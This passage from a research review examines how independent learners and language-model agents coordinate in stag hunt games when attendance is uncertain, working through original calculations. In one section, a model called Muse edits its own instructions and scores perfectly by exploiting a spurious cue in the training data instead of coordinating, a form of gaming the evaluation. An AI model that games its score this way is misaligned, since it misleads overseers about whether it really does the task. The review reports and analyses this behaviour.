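Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner malfunction on some of its steps. Pairs using the safe action kept most of their return, while pairs using the risky action lost much of theirs. But these results are relative to each pair's original return, so a pair that fell from 60 to 30 would still earn more than one that stayed at 20.

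The experiment provides limited evidence about independent learners because a central program computed the equilibrium for both agents at every step, and there was only one training run per setting. A larger value of the risk parameter τ also means more risk aversion in the paper's theory but less in its experiments. The descriptions of the pairs above use the experiments' convention.

#### Damping the updates

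Ganguly and colleagues agree that risk aversion about rewards raises the critical probability. They propose a different kind of caution, in which the learner changes its policy less after taking the risky action if its partner is unpredictable. Their method multiplies r − b in that update by

1 / (1 + βσ²),

where σ² is the estimated variance of the partner's choice and β sets the strength of the damping. Updates after the safe action stay the same.

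By this report's own calculation, whether damping helps depends on the learner's average payoff so far. With β at 1 and a partner that seems equally likely to take either action, the factor is 0.8. In the game with payoffs of 10, 0 and 6, a learner that has averaged 9 a round then keeps moving towards the risky action as long as x exceeds 0.525. For a learner that starts at random and has averaged 5.5, the critical probability rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61. Damping can therefore help to maintain cooperation that is already established, but it does not help learners reach it.

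Ganguly and colleagues report a larger effect. In their table of examples, they predict that the critical probability falls from 0.70 to 0.58 for a stag hunt with payoffs of 5 for success, −5 for failure and 2 for the safe action, but their formula gives 0.68.

They tested the method by adding it to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. Over 3,000 episodes, plain PPO settled on a fluctuating policy that took the risky action about 63 per cent of the time. The version with β = 1 took the risky action consistently, and the version with β = −1, which amplifies the updates, moved to the safe action.

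The partner in this test drew a new random strategy at every step and did not learn. The distribution it drew from appears to favour neither action. Against this partner, the risky action in the paper's example game earns 0 on average and the safe action earns 2. The figure of 63 per cent is therefore little evidence of whether two PPO learners would coordinate, and a learner that always takes the risky action could be making a serious mistake.

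The labels are also inconsistent. A positive β means risk aversion in the theory, but β = 1 is labelled risk-seeking in the PPO experiment. In another simulation, where the partner was noisy 40 per cent of the time, agents with β at 1 or 2 ended up cooperating only about half the time, while those with β at −1 stayed above 90 per cent. This is the opposite of the PPO result, so these experiments do not show which setting is better.

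#### Agents with different attitudes

Making only some agents risk-seeking can leave everyone worse off. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which 30 per cent of a population is risk-seeking and takes the risky action, while the other 70 per cent is risk-averse and takes the safe one. The risk-seeking agents prefer the risky action if 2 per cent of the population takes it, but the risk-averse agents prefer it only if 88 per cent does. At 30 per cent, neither group wants to switch. The average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone takes the safe action and 4 if everyone takes the risky one.

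The safe action in that example yields 3 or 2, depending on the partner's action, so the game is not quite a stag hunt. If the safe action always yielded 2, the split would persist, and the average payoff would fall to 1.76 by this report's own calculation.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ask how a planner could move such a population to the better equilibrium by making some agents more risk-seeking. The planner has to change enough agents and change each of them enough, because neither can make up for a shortfall in the other. As the planner changes more agents, the population can pass through the split state before reaching the better equilibrium, so a half-finished intervention may do harm.

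### Changing the rewards

Another remedy is to reward each learner for its partner's success. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such agents prosocial. If a learner's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's, it gains more from joint success, and the critical probability falls from x\* to x\*/(1 + w). With payoffs of 10, 0 and 6 and w = 1, it drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

Full sharing (w = 1) halves the critical probability in any two-agent stag hunt. The new value is therefore always below one half, so learners that start at random should find the risky action.

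Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that making only one of the two agents prosocial can also help. In the example, if both learners start at 0.5 and have the same step size, the prosocial learner's initial push towards the risky action is four times as strong as its selfish partner's push away from it. The prosocial learner passes 0.6 while its partner is still near 0.49, and from then on the partner also gains by moving towards the risky action.

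Sharing is less effective in larger groups under unanimity. The following figures, also original calculations, assume that every agent receives the group's total payoff.

| Active agents | Critical probability, own payoff | Critical probability, shared payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

With four or more agents, learners that start at random still move to the safe action. Sharing makes a success more valuable to each agent, but the agents still succeed only if they all take the risky action at the same time.

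### Changing the starting policy

Designers can also leave the game unchanged and start the learners on the right side of the critical probability. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* does this by training agents in many versions of the game with randomly altered payoffs, some of which make the risky action easy to learn. The method then tests the resulting policies in the original game, picks the best and continues training it there. The designer has to control all the learners during the first stage.

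Language models start with a policy from their earlier training. That training included text about cooperation, and the models can reason about a partner before receiving any reward.

#### Two agents that can warn each other

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a text game for two such agents. Each must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by giving up 0.10 and a local task worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. Each agent receives 0.15 if its own final choice is correct and another 0.50 if both agents' choices are correct.

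If the agents pass on and use the warnings correctly and cannot guess the unsafe option, the payoffs are as follows, with A's listed first.

| | B investigates | B does the local task |
|---|---|---|
| A investigates | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| A does the local task | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

A partner's warning adds 0.15 to an agent's payoff whether the agent does the local task or investigates, so the local task's payoff varies but the choice is unaffected. Investigating means giving up 0.45, and it gains the agent 0.50 if its partner also investigates. The critical probability is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, which is high enough that independent learners that start at random would fail to coordinate.

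Some language models did much better without any training on the game. GPT-5.6 Sol investigated every time, and both of its agents always chose correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated 90 per cent of the time, and both agents chose correctly in 78 per cent of episodes. Muse Spark 1.1 investigated about half the time, Fable 5 about a quarter of the time, and several smaller models almost never.

Unlike independent learners, the stronger models do not seem to have chosen best replies. If investigating costs more than 0.15, an agent gains by doing the local task even when its partner is certain to investigate, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 0.30, where both agents earn the same whether they both investigate or both do the local task, Sol still investigated 70 per cent of the time. Sol's choices therefore follow the joint outcomes more closely than the gain from changing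 only its own action.

Malenfant also trained some of the smaller models. Imitating scripted successful episodes raised the success rate of SmolLM3-3B from 1 to 65 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone left the rate near its starting level. Adding it after imitation kept the average at 65 per cent but made separate runs more alike. These results fit the idea that the starting policy matters, but they are not a clean test of it, because the reinforcement learning rewarded prescribed actions and correctly structured reasoning rather than the payoffs of the game.

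Imitation did not always produce coordination either. Qwen3-0.6B went from almost never investigating to investigating 75 per cent of the time, but it rarely passed on what it found, and its success rate stayed below 1 per cent.

A team can also score highly even if its agents rarely take the risky action. Malenfant let Muse revise its own instructions to raise the whole team's score, and its success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent, although it had almost stopped investigating. In the training episodes, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and Muse had learned to avoid it. When Malenfant removed this pattern without changing the instructions, its success rate fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed the pattern, the rate fell to zero.

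#### Ten agents under unanimity

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) has ten copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-7B play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. The risky action pays 20 if all ten take it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always pays 12. The model does not train during the game, but each agent sees its own past results and how many agents played safe in the previous round. In some conditions, each agent also sees what particular agents did.

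The payoff ratio is the same as in the earlier ten-agent example, so the critical probability is again about 0.94, and learners that start at random would have almost no chance of coordinating. The language models still coordinated fairly often. Their total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, averaged 2,082 when they could not observe particular agents and 2,408 when they could observe everyone. By this report's own calculation, the total would be 1,540 if all agents always played safe and about 2,566 if all always took the risky action.

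Ilami and Heydari found no significant trend in performance as agents could observe more of the others. Runs with full observation had a higher average than runs without observation, but were slightly more likely to do worse. A few very bad runs without observation probably lowered that group's average.

The instructions encouraged the agents to take the risky action by stating that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on it. Ilami and Heydari had also chosen the unanimity rule because the model coordinated too easily under lower thresholds. All ten agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so they were likely to make similar choices at the start, which separately trained learners might not do.

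The instructions told the agents that at least ten must take the risky action, but not that the group had exactly ten members. An agent therefore could not tell from the instructions whether the hunt could still succeed if one member defected. The group size never changed and no condition stated it, so the experiment cannot show whether omitting it made a difference.

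## Learners that face an unknown or changing number of agents

No published experiment appears to have had independent learners play a stag hunt, or any other game with a quota, when the number of active agents is hidden and changes from round to round. One may exist under another name, because economists write about population uncertainty and computer scientists about open or variable teams. The closest stag hunt result comes from Gonzales and colleagues, who made one partner malfunction, but only after training. Their test therefore cannot show which action the learners would have settled on if their partners had been unreliable from the start.

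The evidence therefore comes from calculations and from experiments that each leave out at least one part of the problem. Figures below without a named source are original calculations for idealised learners.

### What a learner can infer from a failure

In the earlier example, with four potential agents, a quota of three and a safe payoff of 0.4, the risky action can fail because too few others are active, or because enough are active but too many of them play safe. The learner receives 0 in both cases.

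A learner cannot tell from rewards alone whether the others are absent or unwilling, because the chance of success depends only on qx, the product of the probabilities that they are active and that they are willing. The risky action succeeds half the time if the others are always active but willing half the time, and also if they are active half the time but always willing. In the first case the success rate can rise to 1 as the others learn, but in the second it is already at its maximum.

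A learner that only follows its average reward does not need to know which case it is in, but the difference matters to a learner or designer deciding how long to keep trying. The next table shows how often absence, meaning that fewer than two others were active, causes the failure when q is 0.8.

| Others' willingness x | Risky action fails | Share of failures due to absence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 16% |
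| 0.7 | 41% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Early in training, most failures come from refusals, which may stop as the other agents learn. Later, most of the remaining failures come from absences, which will continue even as those agents learn.

Under the unanimity rule, successes are ambiguous rather than failures. A failure always means that an active agent played safe, but a success may mean that every other active agent also took the risky action or that no other agent was active. With q and x both at 0.5, the risky action succeeds 42 per cent of the time, and the agent is alone in 30 per cent of those successes. Someone who saw only the success rate and assumed that every agent was always active would estimate the others' probability of taking the risky action at 0.75 instead of 0.5.

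Some methods try to predict how partners will learn, but they need more information than rewards provide. Ganguly and colleagues note that one of these methods, LOLA, requires access to the partner's learning rule. A learner that does not know who is present is unlikely to have that access.

### When optimism goes wrong

Optimistic learners discount failures. This makes sense when another agent refuses to cooperate, but not when it is absent, since training does not make an absent agent appear. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) warn in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that solving one of the problems independent learners face often leaves them vulnerable to others, and give hysteretic Q-learning as an example.

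The four-agent game shows how this could happen. If hysteretic learners respond to disappointing rewards at a tenth of the normal rate, they prefer the risky action once it succeeds in more than about 6 per cent of attempts, although it must succeed in 40 per cent to be worthwhile. The table compares them with ordinary learners when both start by choosing at random.

| Participation probability q | Ordinary learners earn | Hysteretic learners earn | Hysteretic estimate of the risky action |
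|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.896 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.648 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.84 |
| 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.282 | 0.80 |

At the two higher values of q, optimism helps the learners by keeping them out of the safe equilibrium. At the two lower values, the risky equilibrium does not exist. Each learner would gain by switching to the safe action but does not, because it still estimates the value of the risky action at about twice the safe payoff. Hysteretic learners fail to take up the risky action only when q falls below about 0.30, because successes are then too rare at the start.

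Leniency that fades with experience does better here. A lenient learner that at first uses only the best of every three rewards would adopt the risky action at q = 0.8 and keep it once it began to count every failure, because the true average is by then 0.896. At q = 0.35 it would never adopt the risky action, since even its lenient early estimate is only 0.22. It is difficult to choose when the leniency should end. If it fades before the others have learned, the learner returns to the safe action, and it cannot tell from its rewards whether the remaining failures are refusals that would stop if it stayed lenient longer.

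### Observing or inferring the number

A learner that sees the number of active agents before it chooses can keep a separate estimate for each number. Seeing the number only after the round would also help, because the learner could then forgive failures in rounds where enough agents were present and count the rest in full. At q = 0.35, it would find that enough others are present in only 28 per cent of its rounds, so the risky action would be worth less than 0.4 even if every active partner always took it. This remedy follows from the calculation, and no experiment described here has tried it.

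If the same agents stay active for many rounds, a learner can also infer something about their number. Suppose q is 0.8 and each active agent chooses at random in every round. Before the first attempt, the chance that too few others are present is 10 per cent. It rises to 49 per cent after five failures in a row and 82 per cent after ten, but falls to zero after a single success.

The inference becomes much faster once all active agents are willing to take the risky action, because the first attempt then shows whether enough agents are present. Agents can try the risky action once, continue if it succeeds and play safe if it fails. In episodes of ten rounds at q = 0.35, this earns 0.54 a round, compared with 0.40 for always playing safe and 0.28 for always taking the risky action. Long episodes can therefore make coordination worthwhile at participation levels where it would not be in separate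 rounds.

The learner needs a memory to follow such a plan. The simple Q-learner described earlier has only one estimate per action, so it cannot base its choice on what happened at the start of the episode. Early in training, even a learner with a memory would gain little from its attempts at the start of an episode, since the others are still choosing at random and an attempt could easily fail because they refused.

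#### Estimating the number from collisions

In a multiplayer bandit, several players repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, and players who choose the same option collide and receive nothing. Radio devices looking for free channels face this problem. A player who does not know how many others are playing can estimate this from how often it collides.

Suppose there are ten channels and all players pick one at random in each round of an initial phase. With N players, each one avoids a collision with probability 0.9^(N − 1), so a player collides in 27 per cent of rounds if there are four players and in 34 per cent if there are five. A player needs several hundred rounds to tell these rates apart reliably. The players can then stop choosing at random and spread out over the best channels.

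The method works because everyone behaves in a known way during the first phase, which leaves the number of players as the only unknown. Learners in a stag hunt could do the same. If all four potential agents agreed to choose at random for a while and the active set stayed fixed, a success rate of 50 per cent would mean that four were active, 25 per cent that three were, and zero that too few were active to succeed. But separately trained learners have made no such agreement, and their willingness to hunt the stag changes as they learn. Bandit players also have a different goal, which is to avoid choosing the same option. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, treat bandit collisions as the same problem as a game in which agents are rewarded only if they all act differently.

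### Uncertainty about the payoffs instead

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) hid a different feature of the game from independent learners. They trained ten agents with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. In each of 10,000 training epochs, they drew two of the ten agents and had them play 200 rounds together. The number of active agents was therefore always two, and only the partner changed.

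The pair played a public goods game. Each agent had four coins and either kept them or put them in a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by a factor f and divided it equally between the two, whether or not they had contributed. During training, f varied evenly between 0.5 and 3.5. The agents saw the exact value of f in one condition, and in the other they saw it with random noise that had a standard deviation of 2, which is large compared with the range of f.

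The middle columns of the table give the share of choices in which agents contributed, averaged over 20 runs. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how often a selfish agent would contribute if it used the noisy value optimally.

| Factor f | Exact value seen | Noisy value seen | Best selfish use of the noisy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
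| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The largest fall, from 0.78 to 0.16, occurs at a factor of 1.5, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that contributes four coins gets 2f back, so at f = 1.5 it loses one coin whatever its partner does. The fall is therefore not a coordination failure of the kind found in a stag hunt. Agents that saw the exact factor contributed much more than their self-interest justified. Orzan and colleagues suggest that deep Q-networks may not reach the equilibrium, or that training on many games with higher factors influenced behaviour in this one.

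At f = 3.5, contributing gains an agent three coins whatever its partner does, so doubt about the partner is no reason to contribute less. The fall from 0.98 to 0.40 is therefore a loss for both agents. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because a noisy value sometimes makes a good game look bad. But even allowing for the noise, the learners contributed only about half as often as they should have. The very small network, with four hidden units, may be part of the reason, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

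Orzan and colleagues then added a reward based on what an agent would earn by playing against itself. With noise, this raised contributions from 0.40 to 0.78 at f = 3.5 and from 0.16 to 0.45 at f = 1.5. It also raised them from 0.09 to 0.31 at f = 0.5, where contributing makes both agents worse off. In a stag hunt, a similar reward would remove an agent's doubt about whether its partner was willing to cooperate, but not about whether the partner was present. It would also make the agent overrate the risky action when partners were often absent.

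Hiding the number of agents in a public goods game would create a similar uncertainty. With n agents, each coin returns f/n to its contributor. When f = 3.5, the return is 1.75 with two agents but 0.875 with four, so an agent that did not know n could not tell whether it would gain or lose by contributing. Orzan and colleagues leave games with more than two agents to future work. Their game also has no safe action, because an agent that keeps its coins still receives a share of whatever its partner contributes.

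### Teams whose size varies

Other experiments do vary the number of learning agents, but let them see who is present.

#### Agents that create other agents

In Sharma, Precup and Perkins's *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents can add new members to their team at a cost. In one game, a hunt on a grid, two predators must be near a prey to catch it, which resembles a quota of two. Each predator sees how many predators and prey there are. All predators share the reward for a catch, including those that did not take part, so none can secure a fixed payoff by staying out.

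Sharma and colleagues compared methods that maximise each agent's own return with methods that maximise the team's. The first group included independent Q-learning and PPO, but its agents ran copies of a single network, so they were not separately trained learners in the sense used here. The second group included VDN (value decomposition networks), which trains the agents together by dividing the team's value among them.

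Teams started with two predators and could grow to ten. When the predators divided the reward for each catch, the individual methods avoided adding members because each newcomer reduced everyone's share, while VDN settled on about six predators. When each predator received the full reward for every catch, a team of ten was best even for an agent concerned only with its own return. VDN reached that size easily, but independent Q-learning and PPO did not. The individual methods therefore missed an outcome that was better for every agent, even though the number of agents was visible. However, the agents were deciding whether to give up reward to add a new partner rather than whether to trust an existing one.

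In another game, PuddleBridge, one agent can reach a goal alone by walking through a gate when it is open, but two agents must cooperate to cross some puddles when the gate is closed. Sharma and colleagues used VDN here but gave the agents separate networks. The agents learned to go alone when the gate was open and to create a partner when it was closed. This is less demanding than a stag hunt, because going alone is better whenever it is possible, and an agent that needs a partner can create one.

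Ordinary exploration often became stuck at very small or very large populations, so Sharma and colleagues trained across different team sizes by drawing a random starting size and a random upper limit for each episode. They also told the agents that limit.

#### Drones that fail during a mission

Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained teams of one to eight simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. The drones all used the same policy, and during training a central program that observed the whole team evaluated their actions. Each drone could see the positions of the other active drones, but not of drones that had failed.

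Lamenza and colleagues compared a policy trained on all eight team sizes with one trained only on teams of five. Each test mission began with five drones, which could fail at random during the mission. As failures became more frequent, the success rate fell sharply for the policy trained only on teams of five but stayed high for the policy trained on all sizes. Adding failures to the training did not consistently improve results further. A policy trained without failures completed 99.6 per cent of missions when no drones failed and 99.7 per cent when failures were frequent. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences between the policies may partly reflect chance.

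The result shows the value of training on a range of team sizes, but the task has no safe action and no quota. One drone can finish the work alone, and each additional drone usually speeds it up. Losing a partner therefore slows the team down, whereas in a stag hunt it can reduce the payoff of the risky action to zero.

Lamenza and colleagues also encountered the weighting problem that arises when an active agent estimates the size of its group. A round with eight drones produces eight times as much experience as a round with one, so when they drew all team sizes equally often, most of the learner's experience came from large teams. They corrected this by drawing each size with a probability inversely proportional to it, which raised the success rate of single drones by 9.7 percentage points.

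The same correction could mislead learners in a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a quota of three and groups of two or six, it would raise the critical probability during training from 0.330 to 0.490, so learners that started at x = 0.4 would settle on the safe action instead of the risky one.

Another approach is to enlarge the group in stages. Lamenza and colleagues describe Evolutionary Population Curriculum, an earlier method that trains agents in small groups, combines these into larger ones and keeps the combinations that adapt best. In the reported experiments, agents trained this way did better in large groups than agents trained from scratch. Weber's groups of people also coordinated better when they grew slowly. But a designer selects which agents continue in the curriculum, so its success does not show that independent learners would coordinate as their group grew.

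#### When a policy does not transfer to another size

Patil and colleagues found that the same method can handle a new team size in one task but fail completely in another. Their agents share one policy, train with a common evaluation of the team's actions, and can see one another. Each agent draws a random number and shares it, which gives otherwise identical agents a temporary order and lets them take different roles.

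In two movement tasks, a policy trained with four agents still worked with two to eight. In the game where agents succeed only if they all choose different actions, a policy trained with two agents and three actions never succeeded with three agents, although choosing at random would have succeeded 22 per cent of the time. When Patil and colleagues used the same method to train a policy with three agents, it succeeded every time.

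Adding an agent changes a movement task gradually, and the agents can respond to what they see. In the choice game, two agents need only two of the three actions, so training gives them no example of what a third agent should do. The choice game is a useful warning against relying on the drone results, because a stag hunt also has a sharp boundary between success and failure. But neither of Patil and colleagues' settings includes a safe action, as a stag hunt does.

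#### Unfamiliar teammates

Ad hoc teamwork research studies agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never trained with. Sharma and colleagues describe these agents as sharing a goal with their teammates but being unable to control them or coordinate with them in advance. In the open version, the team can also change over time. N-agent ad hoc teamwork extends the problem from one trained agent to a group of them, which can vary in size and must work with unfamiliar teammates.

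Like a stag hunter, an agent in such a team must predict what others will do from their behaviour. But because the team shares a goal, the agent has no private safe option, and if it can observe its teammates, it already knows they are there. Independent learners in a stag hunt, by contrast, train alongside one another and can adapt to each other over many rounds, but each can secure a fixed payoff alone and may not know who else is active.

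### Waiting for a message from everyone

Team size matters in a different way when agents must know whether they have heard from everyone. In Jha, Faria and colleagues' *s3* (2026), each member of a team of small language models receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits all the numbers in ascending order. An agent therefore has to share its own number and wait until it has heard from all N − 1 teammates, where N is the team size.

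The agents know N because their instructions state it and list their teammates' names. All are copies of one model and, in the main condition, receive the same team reward. An agent cannot succeed by working alone, so the task has no safe alternative.

After training with four agents, the teams succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts. Copies trained to imitate successful teams reached 35 per cent. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct answer, success was 13 per cent. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so under individual rewards many agents learned to read the others' messages without sending any. This failure comes from free-riding rather than from the doubt about others that causes failure in a stag hunt.

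The trained teams still clearly outperformed both comparison groups with eight and twelve agents, but all methods did badly with sixteen. Jha and colleagues point out that each additional member adds another message that can go wrong. If an agent in a team of four has a 90 per cent chance of receiving and recording all three of the others' numbers, the same reliability per message gives it only a 59 per cent chance of getting all fifteen in a team of sixteen. The number of possible sets of messages also grows from 8 with four agents to 32,768 with sixteen, so an agent cannot memorise what to do for each one and needs a rule that it can apply to any N.

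That rule would fail if N were hidden. Suppose a team is equally likely to have four or five members and each message gets through 90 per cent of the time. An agent that has heard from three others should think it 71 per cent likely that nobody is missing. It may give an incomplete list if it answers now, or wait for a teammate that does not exist. It cannot tell from its inbox whether a teammate is silent or absent, just as an agent in a stag hunt cannot tell from its reward whether another agent refused or was absent.

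Early in training, about half the teams had at least one member that never sent its number. By the end, each member broadcast exactly once in about 80 per cent of teams. If the team size were hidden, a missing message would therefore often mean an uncooperative teammate early in training and usually an absent one later. Jha and colleagues did not test this.

They also tested agents on searching a maze, where any agent can find the exit alone and messages help the team divide the work. When each agent had to search by itself, those trained in teams of four did 8 percentage points worse than those trained alone. They did 9 points better in teams of four and 7 points better in teams of six, although the difference at four was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In teams of eight or more there was little difference, because even independent searchers nearly always found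 the exit. These results come from one training run per condition. The agents gave up little by cooperating, since an agent that sends a message can still find the exit itself, whereas a stag hunter has to give up the safe payoff.

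## When beliefs about the number are wrong or differ

Agents may train under one pattern of attendance and then work under another, or work alongside agents that trained elsewhere. They may all be wrong in the same way about how many others to expect, or they may hold different beliefs. No published experiment appears to have tested either case in a stag hunt. Figures below without a named source are original calculations, mostly for the example with four potential agents, a quota of three and a safe payoff of 0.4.

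### When all agents make the same mistake

Suppose one group of agents learned the risky action while everyone was always active. Another group started at random, learned with a participation probability of q = 0.8, and settled on the safe action. Both groups then stop learning and act at some other value of q.

| True q at work | Group that learned the risky action at q = 1 | Group that settled on the safe action at q = 0.8 | Better of the two actions, if all choose it |
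|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.400 | 0.896 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.400 | 0.648 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The first group loses earnings when attendance is low. At q = 0.2, its members earn 0.104 a round instead of 0.4. The second group loses earnings when attendance is high, and its members earn 0.4 a round instead of 1 when everyone is active.

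A wrong belief does no harm unless it leads to the wrong action. If everyone is willing, the risky action has a higher payoff than the safe one whenever q is above 0.433. If all agents believe q is 0.9 when it is 0.5, they still earn 0.5 instead of 0.4. Overestimating attendance can lower the payoff by at most 0.4, which is the safe payoff, and underestimating it can lower the payoff by at most 0.6, the difference between the success and safe payoffs.

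The losses are limited, but they can appear suddenly with a small change in q. Idealised learners that start at random learn the risky action if they train at q = 0.87 and the safe action if they train at q = 0.86. If both groups later work at q = 0.865, the group trained at 0.87 earns 0.95 a round and the group trained at 0.86 earns 0.40.

Under the unanimity rule, learners can earn less if they expect too many agents. Learners that start by choosing actions at random at q = 1 settle on the safe action, because the risky action succeeds only one time in eight. They continue to earn 0.4 when q changes, although they would earn 1 at any q if they all took the risky action. Learners that start at q = 0.2 adopt the risky action, which continues to succeed when attendance rises, as long as they all keep choosing it.

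### Why the safe outcome lasts

If the agents keep learning once deployed, they soon correct their overestimate of attendance. For example, if a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has always succeeded with the risky action and now faces q = 0.2, its estimate of that action's value drops from 1 to below 0.4 after about eleven active rounds on average, and it switches to the safe action.

The opposite error is much harder to correct. An agent that takes the safe action receives a reward of 0.4 whether one other agent is present or three, so it learns something about how many are present only when it tries the risky action.

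Trying the risky action also teaches an agent little about how many others are active. If each agent explores in one round out of ten, it takes the risky action in 5 per cent of rounds. With everyone active, an attempt succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time, because two others must happen to try it in the same round. At q = 0.8, an attempt succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time. An agent would need roughly 3,600 attempts, spread over about 70,000 rounds, to tell these two rates apart reliably.

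Even an agent that could count the others would have no reason to change its action, because it would know that everyone is present but playing safe, which makes the safe action its best choice. Correcting the belief about the number removes the original cause of the failure but leaves the agents in the safe equilibrium. To leave it, they would have to try the risky action together. Over ten rounds of joint attempts, each agent would give up at most 4 in safe payoffs, which it would recover within seven rounds at q = 1, but separately trained agents have not agreed to do this.

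Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2018), in *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games*, analyse a related case in which wrong beliefs can persist. In a selfconfirming equilibrium, every agent does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs, even if they are wrong. Their example is a social network whose users decide how much to post. A user's gain from posting depends on the others, but a user who posts nothing gets zero whatever the others do and so learns nothing. Under the paper's learning rule, users who stop posting never resume.

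In one of Battigalli and colleagues' examples with four users, the only Nash equilibrium has everyone posting, but there are 16 selfconfirming outcomes, one for each set of users who might post. A silent user could escape such an outcome by posting once, because posting is better than staying silent even if nobody else posts. Under a quota, a stag hunter that tries the risky action alone gets nothing and goes back to the safe one. Occasional exploration therefore solves the problem in the posting example but not in the stag hunt with a quota.

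Under unanimity, trying the risky action can correct a coordination failure. Suppose agents settled on the safe action at q = 1 and now work at q = 0.2. An active agent is now alone so often that the risky action pays 0.51 even if every other agent plays safe. The agents keep playing safe only because none of them tries the risky action, and they would discover their mistake after a few attempts.

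### Beliefs that learning cannot repair

The learners discussed so far have no explicit belief about the number. Other agents might assume a fixed value of q and use their experience only to estimate how willing the others are. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) models this kind of learning. Each agent considers a limited set of explanations, all of which may be false. In equilibrium, it believes the one that best fits what it observes and acts optimally on that belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

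Some wrong assumptions are harmless in the four-agent example. Suppose that q is 0.8 and everyone is willing, but the agents assume that all four are always active. They see the risky action succeed 89.6 per cent of the time and conclude that each of the others is willing 80 per cent of the time. That conclusion is false, but the agents still have the correct product of participation and willingness, which is all that matters for their choice. They keep taking the risky action, as they should.

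Now suppose that everyone is always active but the agents assume that q is 0.4. The risky action succeeds every time they all take it. They can best explain this by concluding that the others are completely willing, but with q fixed at 0.4 they still expect success only 35 per cent of the time. They therefore switch to the safe action, even though the risky one has never failed.

Under unanimity, an agent can also make the reverse mistake. With three other agents, an agent that assumes q = 0.2 expects to be alone about half the time. If the other three are in fact always present and always play safe, the risky action fails in every round, but the agent still expects it to pay 0.51. An ordinary independent learner makes neither mistake, because it follows its average reward and needs no model of what produces it.

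### One pessimist among four

When beliefs differ, a single agent can decide the outcome for all. Suppose q is 0.6 and one of the four agents believes it is 0.4. That agent calculates an expected payoff of 0.352 for the risky action, even if everyone is willing to take it, so it always plays safe. Each of the other three can then succeed with the risky action only if the other two are both active.

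| True q | Risky action pays, all four willing | Risky action pays, one always safe | What the other three should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Continue |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.640 | Continue |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.360 | Play safe |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | Play safe |

At q = 0.6, the other three agents earn 0.36 from the risky action, less than the 0.4 guaranteed by the safe one. If they are learning, they switch to the safe action too, and all four earn 0.4 instead of 0.648. The pessimist is still wrong about attendance, but the risky action is now worse than the safe one, as it believed.

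This happens at any q between 0.433 and 0.632. At higher values of q, three willing agents can carry on without the fourth, although they succeed less often than four would unless everyone is always active. Two pessimists make success impossible at every q, because only two agents are left to fill a quota of three.

An optimistic agent can help the group as much as a pessimistic one harms it. At q = 0.8, if one agent takes the risky action whenever it is active, the critical probability for the others falls from 0.541 to 0.349, so learners that start by choosing at random join it instead of drifting to the safe action. The optimist earns slightly less than the safe payoff at first, and then every agent earns 0.896. If that agent always plays safe instead, the critical probability for the others rises to 0.791.

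Agents can do worse when their beliefs about q differ than when they share the same wrong belief. Suppose the true q is 0.8 and each agent expects every other active agent to take the risky action half the time. An agent that believes q is 0.9 then chooses the risky action, and one that believes it is 0.5 chooses the safe one. If all four agents believe 0.9, they earn 0.896 each, and if all four believe 0.5, they earn 0.4 each. If two hold each belief, the two that choose the risky action never fill the quota and earn nothing, so the average payoff is 0.2.

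Such differences arise easily when each agent learns about attendance from only a few rounds. Suppose q is 0.6 and each agent separately observes who turned up in five rounds, giving it 15 observations of the other three agents. Each agent then has a 9.5 per cent chance of estimating q below 0.433 and becoming a pessimist, and a group of four has about a one in three chance of containing at least one pessimist. If each agent observes 20 rounds instead, the group's chance falls to about 1 per cent.

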